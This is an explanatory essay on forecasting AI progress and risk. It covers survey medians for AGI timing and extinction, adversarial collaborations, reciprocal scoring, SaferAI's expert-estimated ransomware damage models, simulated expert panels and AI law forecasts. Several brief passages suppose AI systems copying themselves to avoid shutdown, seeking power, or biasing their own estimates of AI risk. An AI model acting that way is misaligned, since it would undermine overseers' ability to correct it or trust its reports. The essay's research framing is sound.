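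Forecasters have been predicting when human-level AI will arrive since the 1950s. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala reviewed a collection of these predictions in 2012 and found that a popular answer, whatever the decade, was 15 to 25 years ahead. The 2023 survey's estimate of 24 years falls within that range, though this does not make it wrong. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts. Katja Grace later traced this result to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed, so it is not evidence that experts lack special insight.

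In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel estimated when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. This is an easier target than machines that do everything, including physical work, more cheaply than people. Yet the experts' date is three years later than the one AI researchers gave in 2023, despite rapid progress in between.

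The real difference is larger, because the 2050 date assumes that AGI will arrive before 2100. Panellists first gave the chance of that happening, for which the experts' median was 80%, and then gave dates assuming it would. The experts' 50% chance by 2050 on that assumption implies roughly a 40% chance overall. Their conditional chances of 25% by 2039 and 75% by 2065 likewise become about 20% and 60%. The overall chance therefore reaches 50% in the late 2050s, though medians from a group do not multiply exactly. The choice of respondents and the form of the question seem to affect these dates at least as much as several years of AI progress do.

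### When the question is about other people's answers

The panel's AGI question resolves when more than half of the panellists agree that AGI exists. This settles who will judge a vague concept, but panellists then have to predict their colleagues' future standards as well as future AI. The organisers of the 2022 tournament instead chose a single judge, asking whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

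In the panel's first survey, a similar device led the institute to misreport a result. Panellists read scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and outcompetes any human software engineer. The institute asked what percentage of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. The experts' average answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress, and the institute published these as the probabilities of the scenarios themselves.

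But a share of votes is not a probability. An analyst who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 5% chance, but thinks that a fifth of the panel will choose the rapid scenario even if progress is slower, because they interpret the scenario generously. If everyone would choose it after rapid progress, the expected share is 0.05 × 100% + 0.95 × 20% = 24%, almost five times the panellist's probability. The two numbers are sure to match only if the panel will vote unanimously.

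The institute corrected its report after readers objected, according to an update to *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The report now says that the average expert expects 23% of panellists to choose the rapid scenario. The AGI question does not have this fault, because the institute asked for the probability of a majority verdict, not the size of the vote.

Panellists also disagreed about what AI can already do. One critic called even the slow scenario extremely aggressive because it includes AI that can do about half of all freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours. Some respondents thought the world had already reached the slow scenario. Two people can therefore give the same answer about 2030 while expecting quite different amounts of change.

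### Estimates of catastrophe

Experts disagree much more about catastrophe than about dates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) gives the extremes: the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks it is effectively zero. The groups in the 2022 tournament were closer together, but still far apart. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, gives these medians:

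| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people | 2.13% | 12% |

Grace and colleagues asked different groups of AI researchers three versions of a question about humanity's extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with one version for each group.

| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | Median | Mean |
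|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction from loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI advances overall. Yet the researchers' median for loss of control was twice as high. The 100-year deadline did not change the median, although it should lower the answer of anyone who sees some risk after that. Both medians are round numbers, and many respondents may have picked 5% or 10% to mean "unlikely but worth worrying about".

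The format of a question can greatly change people's estimates of small probabilities. In an experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates estimated the risk of extinction. Those who answered in percentages gave a median of 5%. Those who answered in odds, after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, gave about 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower. AI researchers have more practice with numbers, so the format would probably affect them less, but nobody has shown that it would have no effect.

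General pessimism may explain part of the disagreement. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the tournament's forecasts to compare how much respondents worried about AI with the chance they gave a seemingly unrelated catastrophe. The most worried third of respondents put that chance at 0.14%, and the least worried third put it at 0.01%. The essay concludes that the experts are probably too pessimistic, because superforecasters who are too pessimistic or too optimistic get corrected when their forecasts resolve, but specialists in catastrophe may never be corrected.

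This argument about temperament is reasonable, but superforecasters did no better than experts on the questions that have resolved, and they underestimated AI progress by more. Their track records also consist mostly of forecasts about ordinary events, so they are little help in judging whether someone who answers 0.38% should have answered 3%.

Knowledge of AI safety may matter too. *Why do Experts Disagree* finds that the AI experts who knew least about it worried least about catastrophe. Learning the arguments may make people worried, or worried people may seek out the arguments, and a single survey cannot separate the two explanations. The tournament's experts were not a neutral sample either, since about 42% had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people consider AI an existential threat.

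In Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander asks whether he should lower his own 33% estimate of extinction from AI because such tournaments seem trustworthy. They have been reliable on questions that resolve within months or a few years. On extinction from AI, the tournament is good evidence of what careful people believed in 2022 but much weaker evidence of the risk.

### Months of argument

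Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion did little to bring the two groups closer together, although the organisers rewarded good arguments. Sharing information should have narrowed the gap if the groups had disagreed only because they held different information. The researchers think participants may have looked for confirmation of what they already believed, since they would never face embarrassment over the outcome. As support, they note that the people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future.

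That pattern also has an innocent explanation, since someone who thinks AI becomes dangerous only once it far exceeds human abilities should expect a fairly normal next few years. Poor discussion may also have contributed. One participant wrote afterwards that only about a third of their group had joined in.

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and more time in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why. In April and May 2023, 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks with 11 experts who were worried about AI. The sceptics typically put in 80 hours and the worried experts 31. In the study, existential catastrophe meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

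| Median answer | Sceptics | Worried experts |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI beats people at over 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm of some kind within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

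Many participants said that something other than the arguments caused the small changes in their estimates. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was not the main problem. The groups also did not disagree about whether AI would become very capable this century. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried experts started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both are base rates of a sort, and there is no agreed rule for choosing which one applies to AI.

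The worried experts also trusted arguments with several theoretical steps more than the sceptics did. One reader suggested that their position requires such arguments, since anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory to explain it. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that the worried experts' failure to persuade skilled forecasters is a bad sign for their argument. The second point is weaker because the same forecasters were also slow to expect AI progress.

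The agreement on the 1,000-year question is easy to overrate. That question covers a longer period than the 2100 question, and it counts large falls in population and very low well-being as well as extinction. Either difference could explain the agreement. Nobody can score the answers against what actually happens. The organisers also picked participants for their disagreement, so the collaboration doesn't show how common each view is.

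Events may change forecasters' minds more than arguments do. In mid-2025 and spring 2026, the institute's panel forecast AI's impact by 2040 on a scale from 1 to 10, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the difference. The scale measures importance, not danger, but the superforecasters' average rose noticeably in nine months without an organised debate.

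### Scoring forecasts against another panel

Forecasters cannot be rewarded in 2026 for accuracy about 2100, so reciprocal scoring uses other people's judgment in place of the outcome. Two panels of skilled forecasters work separately on the same question, and each forecaster's score depends on how closely they predict the other panel's median. If the other panel is well informed and trying to be accurate, the best way to predict its median is to study the question. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) list such "intersubjective" measures among the ways to identify skilled forecasters when questions will not resolve for years, and the organisers of the 2022 tournament used them.

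Organisers can test the method of rewarding people for matching another panel's forecasts on questions that do resolve. When Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and others did this in 2021, people rewarded for matching another panel were about as accurate as people rewarded for matching the outcome. This is good evidence that the reward makes people work at a question, but it does not show that their answers are right on questions where everyone lacks information.

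Suppose one superforecaster in 2022 had good private reasons to give the eventual MATH score a 60% chance, while the others gave it 9.3%. Judged against the outcome, an answer of 60% would have received a Brier score of 0.16 and an answer of 9.3% would have received 0.82, where lower is better. Under reciprocal scoring, the well-informed forecaster would have done better to answer 9.3%. The method penalises people who know something that others do not, and it cannot detect a mistake that both panels share.

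In the tournament, the strongest believers in AI risk expected other people's long-range forecasts to be higher than they were. They would lose points for this under reciprocal scoring, even though they may have been right about AI.

### Looking for early signs

Another approach is to find events in the next few years that would change people's estimates for 2100. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what would substantially raise or lower their estimates of the probability of extinction from AI. They turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely they would consider extinction if it did or did not happen.

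The researchers ranked the questions by "value of information", which measures how much a forecaster expects an answer to change their estimate. An event that would change the estimate a lot still counts for little if it is almost impossible. For example, a forecaster might put extinction at 1% and the chance of some warning event at 10%. If the event would raise the extinction estimate to 5%, its absence must lower it to about 0.56%, because 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.56% ≈ 1%. On the Brier scale, the forecaster expects to gain about 0.00018 from learning whether the event happens. That is about 1.8% of the maximum, which is the 0.0099 they would expect to gain from learning whether extinction itself happens.

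The study's scores, which are also percentages of the maximum, were of similar size:

| Question | Value for superforecasters |
|---|---|
| AI causes large-scale deaths and the response is ineffectual | 6.34% |
| AI cuts off many people's money, votes, movement or internet access by 2030 | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning | 1.68% |
| Developers have to disable a costly AI system that seeks power, by 2050 | 1.59% |
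| Best of ten popular questions from forecasting websites | 0.28% |

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The comparison relies on eight raters, and the websites had not chosen their questions for this purpose. The finding is still useful to organisers, who can easily fill a panel's time with questions whose answers would not change anyone's mind.

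The most informative question is also the least useful as a warning, since people would already be dying in large numbers. Questions about earlier signs were much less informative. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The organisers expected its resolution in 2030 to close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. The worried experts most wanted evidence from research on making AI follow human intentions, while the sceptics most wanted evidence about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power.

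In 2030 the organisers will be able to score the short-range forecasts and check whether people changed their long-range estimates as they had said they would. If a forecaster said they would double an estimate in response to some evidence, and then finds a reason not to, they have shown that the estimate did not depend on that evidence. But value of information only measures expected changes of opinion. A forecaster who is wrong about how an early sign relates to extinction can update exactly as promised and still end up further from the truth.

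### Are the numbers too unreliable for policy?

In a 2024 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, but no comparable set of cases exists for extinction by AI. Astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path from physical laws, but no equivalent theory exists for AI. That leaves subjective judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor regard the resulting estimates as feelings dressed up as numbers. They think governments need better grounds for imposing burdensome restrictions on people who reasonably disagree, and they favour policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible.

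They also point out that forecasting records are weak evidence of skill with tiny probabilities. If the true chance of an event is 0.38% and a forecaster says 3%, the error adds (0.03 − 0.0038)², or about 0.0007, to the expected Brier score, which is easy to miss in any normal tournament. Among 100 independent events, the chance that none happens is about 5% if each has a 3% chance, and 68% if each has a 0.38% chance. Organisers could therefore in principle distinguish a forecaster who says 3% from one who says 0.38% with a few hundred such questions, but the result would only show skill at those questions, none of which would closely resemble extinction by AI.

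The evidence from surveys and panels mostly supports this criticism. Changes in question wording shift the answers by large factors, careful discussion does not bring people's views closer together, and accuracy on short-range questions was unrelated to views on long-range risk. Sarma and colleagues also complain that the field has too few resolved forecasts to check anyone's calibration.

The best reply is that officials cannot avoid the question. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that people who debate AI policy already rely on implicit forecasts, and that it is better to state them openly, even though both experts and superforecasters might be wrong. Suppose that a safety rule would remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe, and that society values avoiding the catastrophe at 1,000 times the cost of the rule.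 The rule is worth its cost if the probability *p* satisfies

*p* × 0.1 × 1,000 > 1,

which means any *p* above 1%. An official who rejects the rule on grounds of cost is acting as if the risk were below 1%, whether or not they ever name a number. Narayanan and Kapoor's preference for policies that pay off without any existential risk has the same consequence, because it rules out this one.

That reply is correct, but the decision implies only that *p* is above or below 1%, and the argument gives no reason to think that a panel knows which. The rule would fail on the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% and pass on the experts' 3%. A rule that cost a tenth as much would pass on both estimates, and one that cost ten times as much would fail on both. The panels' disagreement matters only for policies whose break-even probability lies between the two estimates. For those policies, an official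 has no tested way to choose between the two groups. Narayanan and Kapoor could add that a government's duty to justify restrictions is a political principle and does not depend on any forecast.

A second reply is that even the sceptics' number is alarming. Many of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration thought their own estimates were worryingly high, and few people would board an aeroplane with a 0.12% chance of crashing. But this reply assumes that 0.12% is roughly right. If a change of format can move some people's answers from 5% to 1 in 15 million, 0.12% can hardly be a safe lower limit. The reply does work against anyone who cites the superforecasters as proof that the risk is negligible.

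Some critics would ask experts for more than one number. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) gives the example of a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. You might estimate the chance of rolling a star at 1/3, because a third of the sides you have seen have one. But you have firm evidence of a star on only one of the six sides, so your "belief" is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so the "plausibility" is 4/6. The gap between belief and plausibility shows how much you do not know.

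Lohn applies this to the 25% that the worried experts gave. One expert might have strong evidence on both sides, with 25% of the weight for catastrophe and 75% against. Another might have almost no evidence, with 0.1% for catastrophe, 0.3% against and 99.6% unknown. Both would state a probability of 25%, but research could change the second expert's mind much more easily. Officials would benefit from asking how strong the evidence is on each side, but the answers would be no easier to check, and the second expert's range of 0.1% to 99.7% would not tell the official whether to adopt the safety rule.

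The rule's value also depends on the assumption that it removes a tenth of the risk, and experts may know even less about that fraction than about the risk itself. Sarma and colleagues observe that decision-makers can learn little from a forecast of a 20% chance about whether a particular action would change that chance. They recommend asking instead how the forecast differs under different policies.

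## Expert estimates inside AI risk models

Nobody knows from experience how much damage AI-assisted ransomware, software that criminals use to lock a victim's files and demand payment, will do in a year. A panel could guess the total, or an analyst could split it into factors, such as the number of criminal groups, how often each one attacks, how often an attack succeeds and how much a successful attack costs the victim. A security specialist may know a lot about some of these factors but have no basis for estimating the total.

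Nuclear engineers have worked this way since 1975, when a large American study estimated the chance of a reactor disaster from the chances of the smaller failures that would have to combine to cause it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, note that the method assumes engineers can list in advance the ways a system might fail, an assumption that fits general-purpose AI poorly. The method also takes a lot of expert time. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, cite a 1990 assessment of five American nuclear plants in which several hundred experts estimated hundreds of quantities over several years.

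SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, has tried to adapt the method. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) sets out the general procedure. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it in nine models of cyberattacks, ranging from fraud by amateurs to espionage by a leading state.

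### Ransomware against small companies

One of the nine models concerns groups of about ten professional criminals who attack small and medium-sized companies. Murray and colleagues first estimated the yearly damage in a world where AI gives the attackers no useful help:

10 groups × 200 attacks each × 6.4% success × $0.8 million per success ≈ $102 million.

An attack has to get through a series of steps, and the 6.4% is the product of the estimated chances of completing each one. The researchers estimated each chance on the assumption that the attacker had completed the step before. The cost consists of about $650,000 for recovery and $165,000 for ransom. They calculated the ransom portion by assuming that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000.

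AI could change any of these factors, but experts can estimate the change only if they know how capable the AI is. The researchers described its capability using two benchmarks: Cybench, which draws on hacking competitions, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws that outsiders were rewarded for finding. Each expert read a benchmark task, imagined that the criminals had an AI able to solve it and every easier task, and estimated one factor, such as the number of groups. The model had ten factors, each considered at five levels of AI capability, so every expert had to make 50 estimates. For each one, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, their confidence that the true value lay in that range, and their reasons.

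The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The experts answered in two rounds under the IDEA protocol, with superforecasters leading a discussion in between. A simulation then combined their answers. In each of many thousands of runs, it picked an expert at random, drew a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplied the values to estimate yearly damage. Together, these estimates form a distribution. Because each estimate uses only one expert's answers, an expert who is pessimistic about every factor produces some very large estimates, which would be much rarer if the simulation mixed the answers of different experts.

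The experts had to imagine an AI that matches no real system. The researchers ranked 47 BountyBench tasks by difficulty, and the best system they knew of had solved the tasks ranked 3, 5, 29, 35 and 41. These ranks add up to 113, and the ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, so the researchers treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. This convention is workable, but it is hard to say whether criminals would gain more from the imagined AI or the real one.

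### What the experts and the models concluded

In seven of the nine models, the AI of October 2025 raised the expected damage above what it would be without AI. An AI that could reliably solve every task in both benchmarks raised it considerably further. The 2025 AI increased the expected damage most in the model of phishing by amateurs, but the researchers found no general rule about whether AI helps weak or strong attackers more. None of the four main factors drove the increase across all the models.

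Human experts worked only on the model of ransomware against small companies. For the others, Murray and colleagues asked the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 to play five security specialists, and one human expert checked for implausible answers. In the two exceptional models, AI appeared to reduce the damage. The simulated experts had argued that current AI would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But they had also given narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the estimates without AI, which removed some of the highest values and so lowered the average. At least part of the apparent reduction therefore comes from the method. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

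Even the number of groups, a single factor in the ransomware model, was very uncertain. The simulated experts' most likely number was 12 with the AI of 2025, with a 90% range of about 4 to 58. With an AI that solved every task, the most likely number was 18 and the range was 5 to 64. The uncertainty in these estimates is much larger than the effect of better AI. The estimates for more capable AI soon became the relevant ones. The researchers had used a Cybench score of 55% for current AI, but the best score was 82% by the end of 2025, according to the results of AI Digest's survey.

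The human experts expected AI to increase the damage far more than the simulated experts did, in some cases by over ten times as much. They also disagreed with each other much more about quantities than about probabilities, and their disagreement about quantities grew as the imagined AI became more capable. This is partly because probabilities are capped at 100%, while quantities such as the number of criminals are not capped.

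Their reasons help to explain the rest. Some thought that a newcomer's main difficulty is getting accepted by an established criminal organisation, which AI would not make easier. Others expected new groups to manage without one. The experts also disagreed about whether an AI that programs well would also negotiate a ransom well, and many found it hard to infer anything about this from a hacking test. A better benchmark would not resolve these disagreements, because they are about criminals and company policy.

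Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their answers were far from the group's average, as people who know that others disagree with them arguably should. The correlation between distance and width averaged 0.38, but varied from 0.08 to 0.8 across experts. One expert estimated a factor at a third of its value without AI, apparently overlooking that value, and another gave the same answer for all five levels of capability. Some lapses are to be expected when each person gives 50 estimates, and splitting a question into more factors will probably cause more of them.

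### How errors multiply

Suppose a model multiplies five factors, and the 90% range for each runs from a third of the best guess to three times the best guess. Multiplying numbers means adding their logarithms. If the errors are independent, their variances on the logarithmic scale also add, so the typical error on that scale grows by a factor of √5 and the product is uncertain by a factor of 3^√5, or about 12. If the errors are perfectly correlated, the product is uncertain by a factor of 3⁵, or 243.

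Cases in between follow from the same reasoning as the formula for pooled forecasts. Five errors have 5 variances and 20 covariances, so if *r* is the correlation between any two errors, the product is uncertain by a factor of

3^√(5 + 20*r*).

The table applies this to a best guess of $102 million, as if five factors of this kind lay behind it:

| Correlation between errors | Uncertainty of the product | 90% range for yearly damage |
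|---|---|---|
| 0 | factor of 12 | $9 million to $1.2 billion |
| 0.3 | factor of 38 | $2.7 million to $3.9 billion |
| 1 | factor of 243 | $0.4 million to $25 billion |

Splitting the question can still be worthwhile. If experts who guessed the total directly would be uncertain by a factor of 100, using the five factors gives a better estimate as long as the correlation is below about 0.63. Above that, splitting the question takes a lot of work and gives a worse estimate.

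The errors could easily be in the same direction, because an expert who overrates AI will probably overrate its effect on every step of an attack. A ten-step attack succeeds 5.6% of the time if each step succeeds 75% of the time, and 10.7% of the time if each step succeeds 80% of the time. A bias of five percentage points, which would be hard to notice in a single answer, nearly doubles the estimated success rate of the whole attack.

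Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five factors has 10 pairwise correlations to estimate, and a model with ten factors has 45. Most AI risk models assume the factors are independent. SaferAI's simulation does better, because it draws each total from one expert and all the estimates depend on the AI's benchmark scores. But it cannot correct an error that all nine experts share.

Wide uncertainty also raises the expected damage, which is the average over all possible outcomes. If the logarithm of the damage follows a bell curve, an uncertainty factor of 12 makes the average about three times the median, because rare, enormous totals pull the average up. In the human experts' results, the average was higher than three-quarters of the simulated totals. Under the same assumption, the 90% range extends at least a factor of nine above and below the median. The expected damage therefore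 depends heavily on the most extreme answers of a few people.

Comparisons of damage with and without AI are more reliable than the damage totals. If the researchers have overestimated the number of groups threefold in both cases, the error cancels when they divide one damage figure by the other. This supports Murray and colleagues' view that their results are better suited to setting priorities than to predicting losses. But errors cancel only if they change both figures by the same factor, and a mistake about how many new criminals AI will attract affects only the figure with AI.

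### Simulated panels

SaferAI used simulated experts for its other models because nine human experts had taken weeks or months to supply the estimates for one. Fritz, who had also contributed to SaferAI's models, tested such simulated panels more thoroughly with Lorenz. Their full procedure is a two-round Delphi exercise in which five copies of a language model play different specialists and another copy summarises the arguments.

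To test the simulated experts on questions with known answers, the researchers took the published scores of AI systems on three hacking benchmarks, hid one score at a time and asked for an estimate based on the others in a single round. Estimates from the two leading models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, had correlations of 0.91 to 0.98 with the true scores. They missed by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other scores. When the researchers hid the names of the systems and benchmarks, the correlations fell sharply and became negative on two of the benchmarks, so the estimates depended on prior information about the systems.

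These are good results on fairly easy questions. Someone who knows how 19 systems performed can usually place the twentieth among them, and anyone who wants the true score can run the test. On one benchmark, the panels made their largest errors when the hidden system was better than all the others, a case closer to the estimates a risk model requires. The simulated experts' ranges contained the true score in only 39 to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

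Lorenz and Fritz also compared simulated panels with human ones in three studies where nobody knows the right answers:

- In an earlier SaferAI study, two human panels estimated how likely criminals with AI of various abilities were to succeed at one stage of an attack. The human panels differed from each other by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's panel differed from one of them by only 5 points and Opus 4.1's by 12.8.
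- In the ransomware model, the simulated panels were close to the human experts on probabilities but not on the numbers of groups and attacks. Opus 4.1 predicted larger increases than the humans for the most capable AI, whereas Sonnet 4.5 had been more cautious than the humans in SaferAI's own comparison.
- In the 2018 panel on ice sheets, the median human estimate of the ice sheets' contribution to sea level by 2050 under high warming was 120 mm. Both simulated panels gave about 65 mm. For 2300, the two simulated panels differed from each other by a factor of 2.6.

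Two human panels can differ by 16.6 points, so a simulated panel's agreement with a human panel is weak evidence of accuracy. The pattern of disagreement between simulated and human panels is more informative. They agree on cases close to known figures and diverge on distant dates, highly capable AI and quantities without an upper limit, the cases where decision-makers most need help.

Simulated experts also vary less than they appear to. In the ransomware study, different specialists played by the same language model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round and 0.5 after reading the summary. The same specialist played by different language models differed by 4.8 points in the first round and 4.4 after the summary. Five personas played by one model therefore add little to what one provides, and an organiser who wants a second opinion needs a second language model. The final spread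 within a panel is a poor measure of how uncertain the answer is.

Simulated panels are most useful for finding faults in a question. In the ransomware study, they estimated oddly low ransoms. Lorenz and Fritz read the reasoning and found that four of the five simulated specialists in each panel had started from $165,000, the average over all successful attacks, when the question was about the $550,000 that a paying victim pays. After the researchers reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. An organiser could run such a check before consulting the human experts.

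### Which factors can anyone check?

Jackson and colleagues report on a workshop where 22 experts discussed what AI risk models still lack. Three of the colleagues also worked on SaferAI's models, so the paper is partly self-criticism. Participants said that few people know both the relevant harm and the technology well enough to give useful estimates, which fits SaferAI's difficulty in recruiting experts. Superforecasters might fill some of the gap, but nobody has shown that they can judge how much a given AI ability helps with a particular step of an attack. Some participants also distrusted using AI systems to simulate experts, because an advanced system might bias its estimates of AI risk and there are few outcomes that would expose the bias.

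Participants also raised the lack of known outcomes, which affects human experts just as much. The catastrophes that the models describe have not happened. Cyberattacks have, but victims conceal them, criminals do not publish their failures, and common databases of software flaws rarely record whether AI played a part. The factors differ in how far evidence could check them:

| Factor | Possible evidence | What remains a guess |
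|---|---|---|
| Damage per successful attack | Traced payments and surveys of victims | Losses that victims conceal |
| Attacks per group | Records of police and security companies | Failed attacks that nobody noticed |
| Success rate with AI | Trials that give AI to some people and not to others | Success against real defenders, who adapt |
| Number of criminals AI attracts | Counts of active groups | How much of any change is due to AI |

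Sources disagree even about the quantities in the first row. Of those SaferAI consulted for its ransomware model, one puts the average ransom payment at $550,000 and another at $3.9 million, partly because they cover different years and companies of different sizes. Two of the sources found that about 30% of victims pay, but a survey by the security company Sophos implied more than 56%. An analyst who compares the sources may be more useful for such questions than a panel of experts.

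Murray and colleagues checked their ransomware estimates against an outside figure. Their estimates imply that each criminal collects about $210,000 a year in ransom, or about $600 million in total for the roughly 3,000 criminals they believe are active. The analysis company Chainalysis put worldwide ransom payments in 2024 at $813 million. The match is encouraging, but it tests only part of the model. The calculation leaves out the model's ten groups and the recovery costs, which make up four-fifths of the damage. Doubling the number of attacks and halving the success rate would also have given the same result.

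The estimates of AI's effect are even harder to check. To estimate the number of criminals from an AI's score on a hacking benchmark, an expert has to guess how people will respond to a new opportunity, which is much of what made the original question hard. The researchers concede that the size of a ransom probably has little to do with either benchmark. For these factors, splitting the question has mostly moved the guesswork to a different step, though readers can at least see which step it is.

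Murray and colleagues at SaferAI argue that numerical estimates have an advantage because a number is easier to refute than a word such as "significantly". If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and none appears, someone can find the faulty assumption. This would work for an error that large, but smaller errors would be hard to detect. In Sophos's surveys, the mean ransom payment rose 2.6-fold in one year and the average payment fell by half the next, so a 50% increase caused by AI could easily go unnoticed among other changes.

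Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model when nobody can test the whole. A trial could measure how much AI helps novice hackers with one challenge, and researchers could compare the result with the experts' estimate for that step. This seems the most promising of the replies, especially since biosecurity experts misjudged a threshold that a test could settle. They also recommend building several models with different assumptions. Two models may produce different estimates of the total damage but the same answer about which safeguard would prevent most of it, which may be all an official needs. That agreement is weaker evidence, though, if the same small group of specialists supplied the estimates for both models.

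Other objections concern what the models omit. Defenders will use AI too, but SaferAI's models keep defences fixed. Their nine scenarios cover only some of the ways to do harm, and workshop participants thought that many current methods may produce only a lower limit on the total risk. A lower limit is enough for comparing safeguards but not for declaring an AI system safe. Adding detail will not necessarily help, because each new factor needs another estimate. A more basic criticism from the workshop was that researchers often ask experts because the available tests do not measure what a risk model needs, in which case better tests would be more useful than larger panels.

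### Legal requirements

Regulators have begun to require this kind of work before researchers agree on how to do it. The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. A voluntary Code of Practice sets out one way to fulfil them, but companies may choose another, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains.

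Companies that sign the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) promise to keep the "systemic risks" of their models, meaning large-scale harms such as cyberattacks or loss of control, at an acceptable level. According to Jackson and colleagues, these companies must both model and estimate the risks using "state of the art" methods, which the Code does not define. The Code allows a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk, so a company whose model fails even the simplest hacking tasks might not need an expert panel. A company with a more capable model still has to estimate the risk, and expert judgment is one of the few methods available.

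California's frontier AI law, SB 53, makes developers assess and publish their "catastrophic" risks, which Jackson and colleagues describe as those that could contribute to an event with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. You cannot tell from an expected yearly loss whether a risk crosses that threshold. SaferAI's $102 million comes from about 128 successful attacks that cost $0.8 million each. A single $1.02 billion attack once every ten years would have the same expected yearly loss, but only that attack would cross the threshold. A developer would need the probability of one very costly event. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that experts find such rare extremes hard to estimate and that their own method does not model them separately.

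## Policy questions: conditional forecasts and planning without agreed probabilities

A legislator considering a law like California's SB 53 might want to know whether it will pass, what it would change, whether another measure would be better, and how much risk the public should accept. Panel organisers often put all four questions to the same experts. Only the first is an ordinary forecast that someone can score within a year or two.

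### Will it pass?

Forecasting websites asked their users about several AI laws and rules in 2025. On Metaculus' *Will the US pass a federal bill on AI regulation*, the community forecast early on, when 25 people had answered, was a 65% chance that a law would pass before the end of the year. By August it had fallen to 5%, according to Metaculus' *Will the community prediction be higher than 35.00% on 2025-08-29* (2025).

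Congress did not pass such a law. *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026), the law firm Steptoe's list of selected bills, includes only one that was enacted. This is the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the U.S. federal government enact legislation* had noted beforehand that this act does not regulate AI systems. It required binding rules aimed specifically at AI, and did not count executive orders, research funding or general privacy laws. The last forecast by the initiative's users was 1%.

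The same website asked whether the United States would introduce new or expanded export controls on AI chips, cloud computing or models in 2025, not counting controls aimed at a single country. Users gave this a 55% chance on 9 May and 10% three weeks before the end of the year, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions*. The last forecast, in the Initiative's *Will the United States implement new or expanded export controls*, was 5%. The government introduced no controls that met the conditions.

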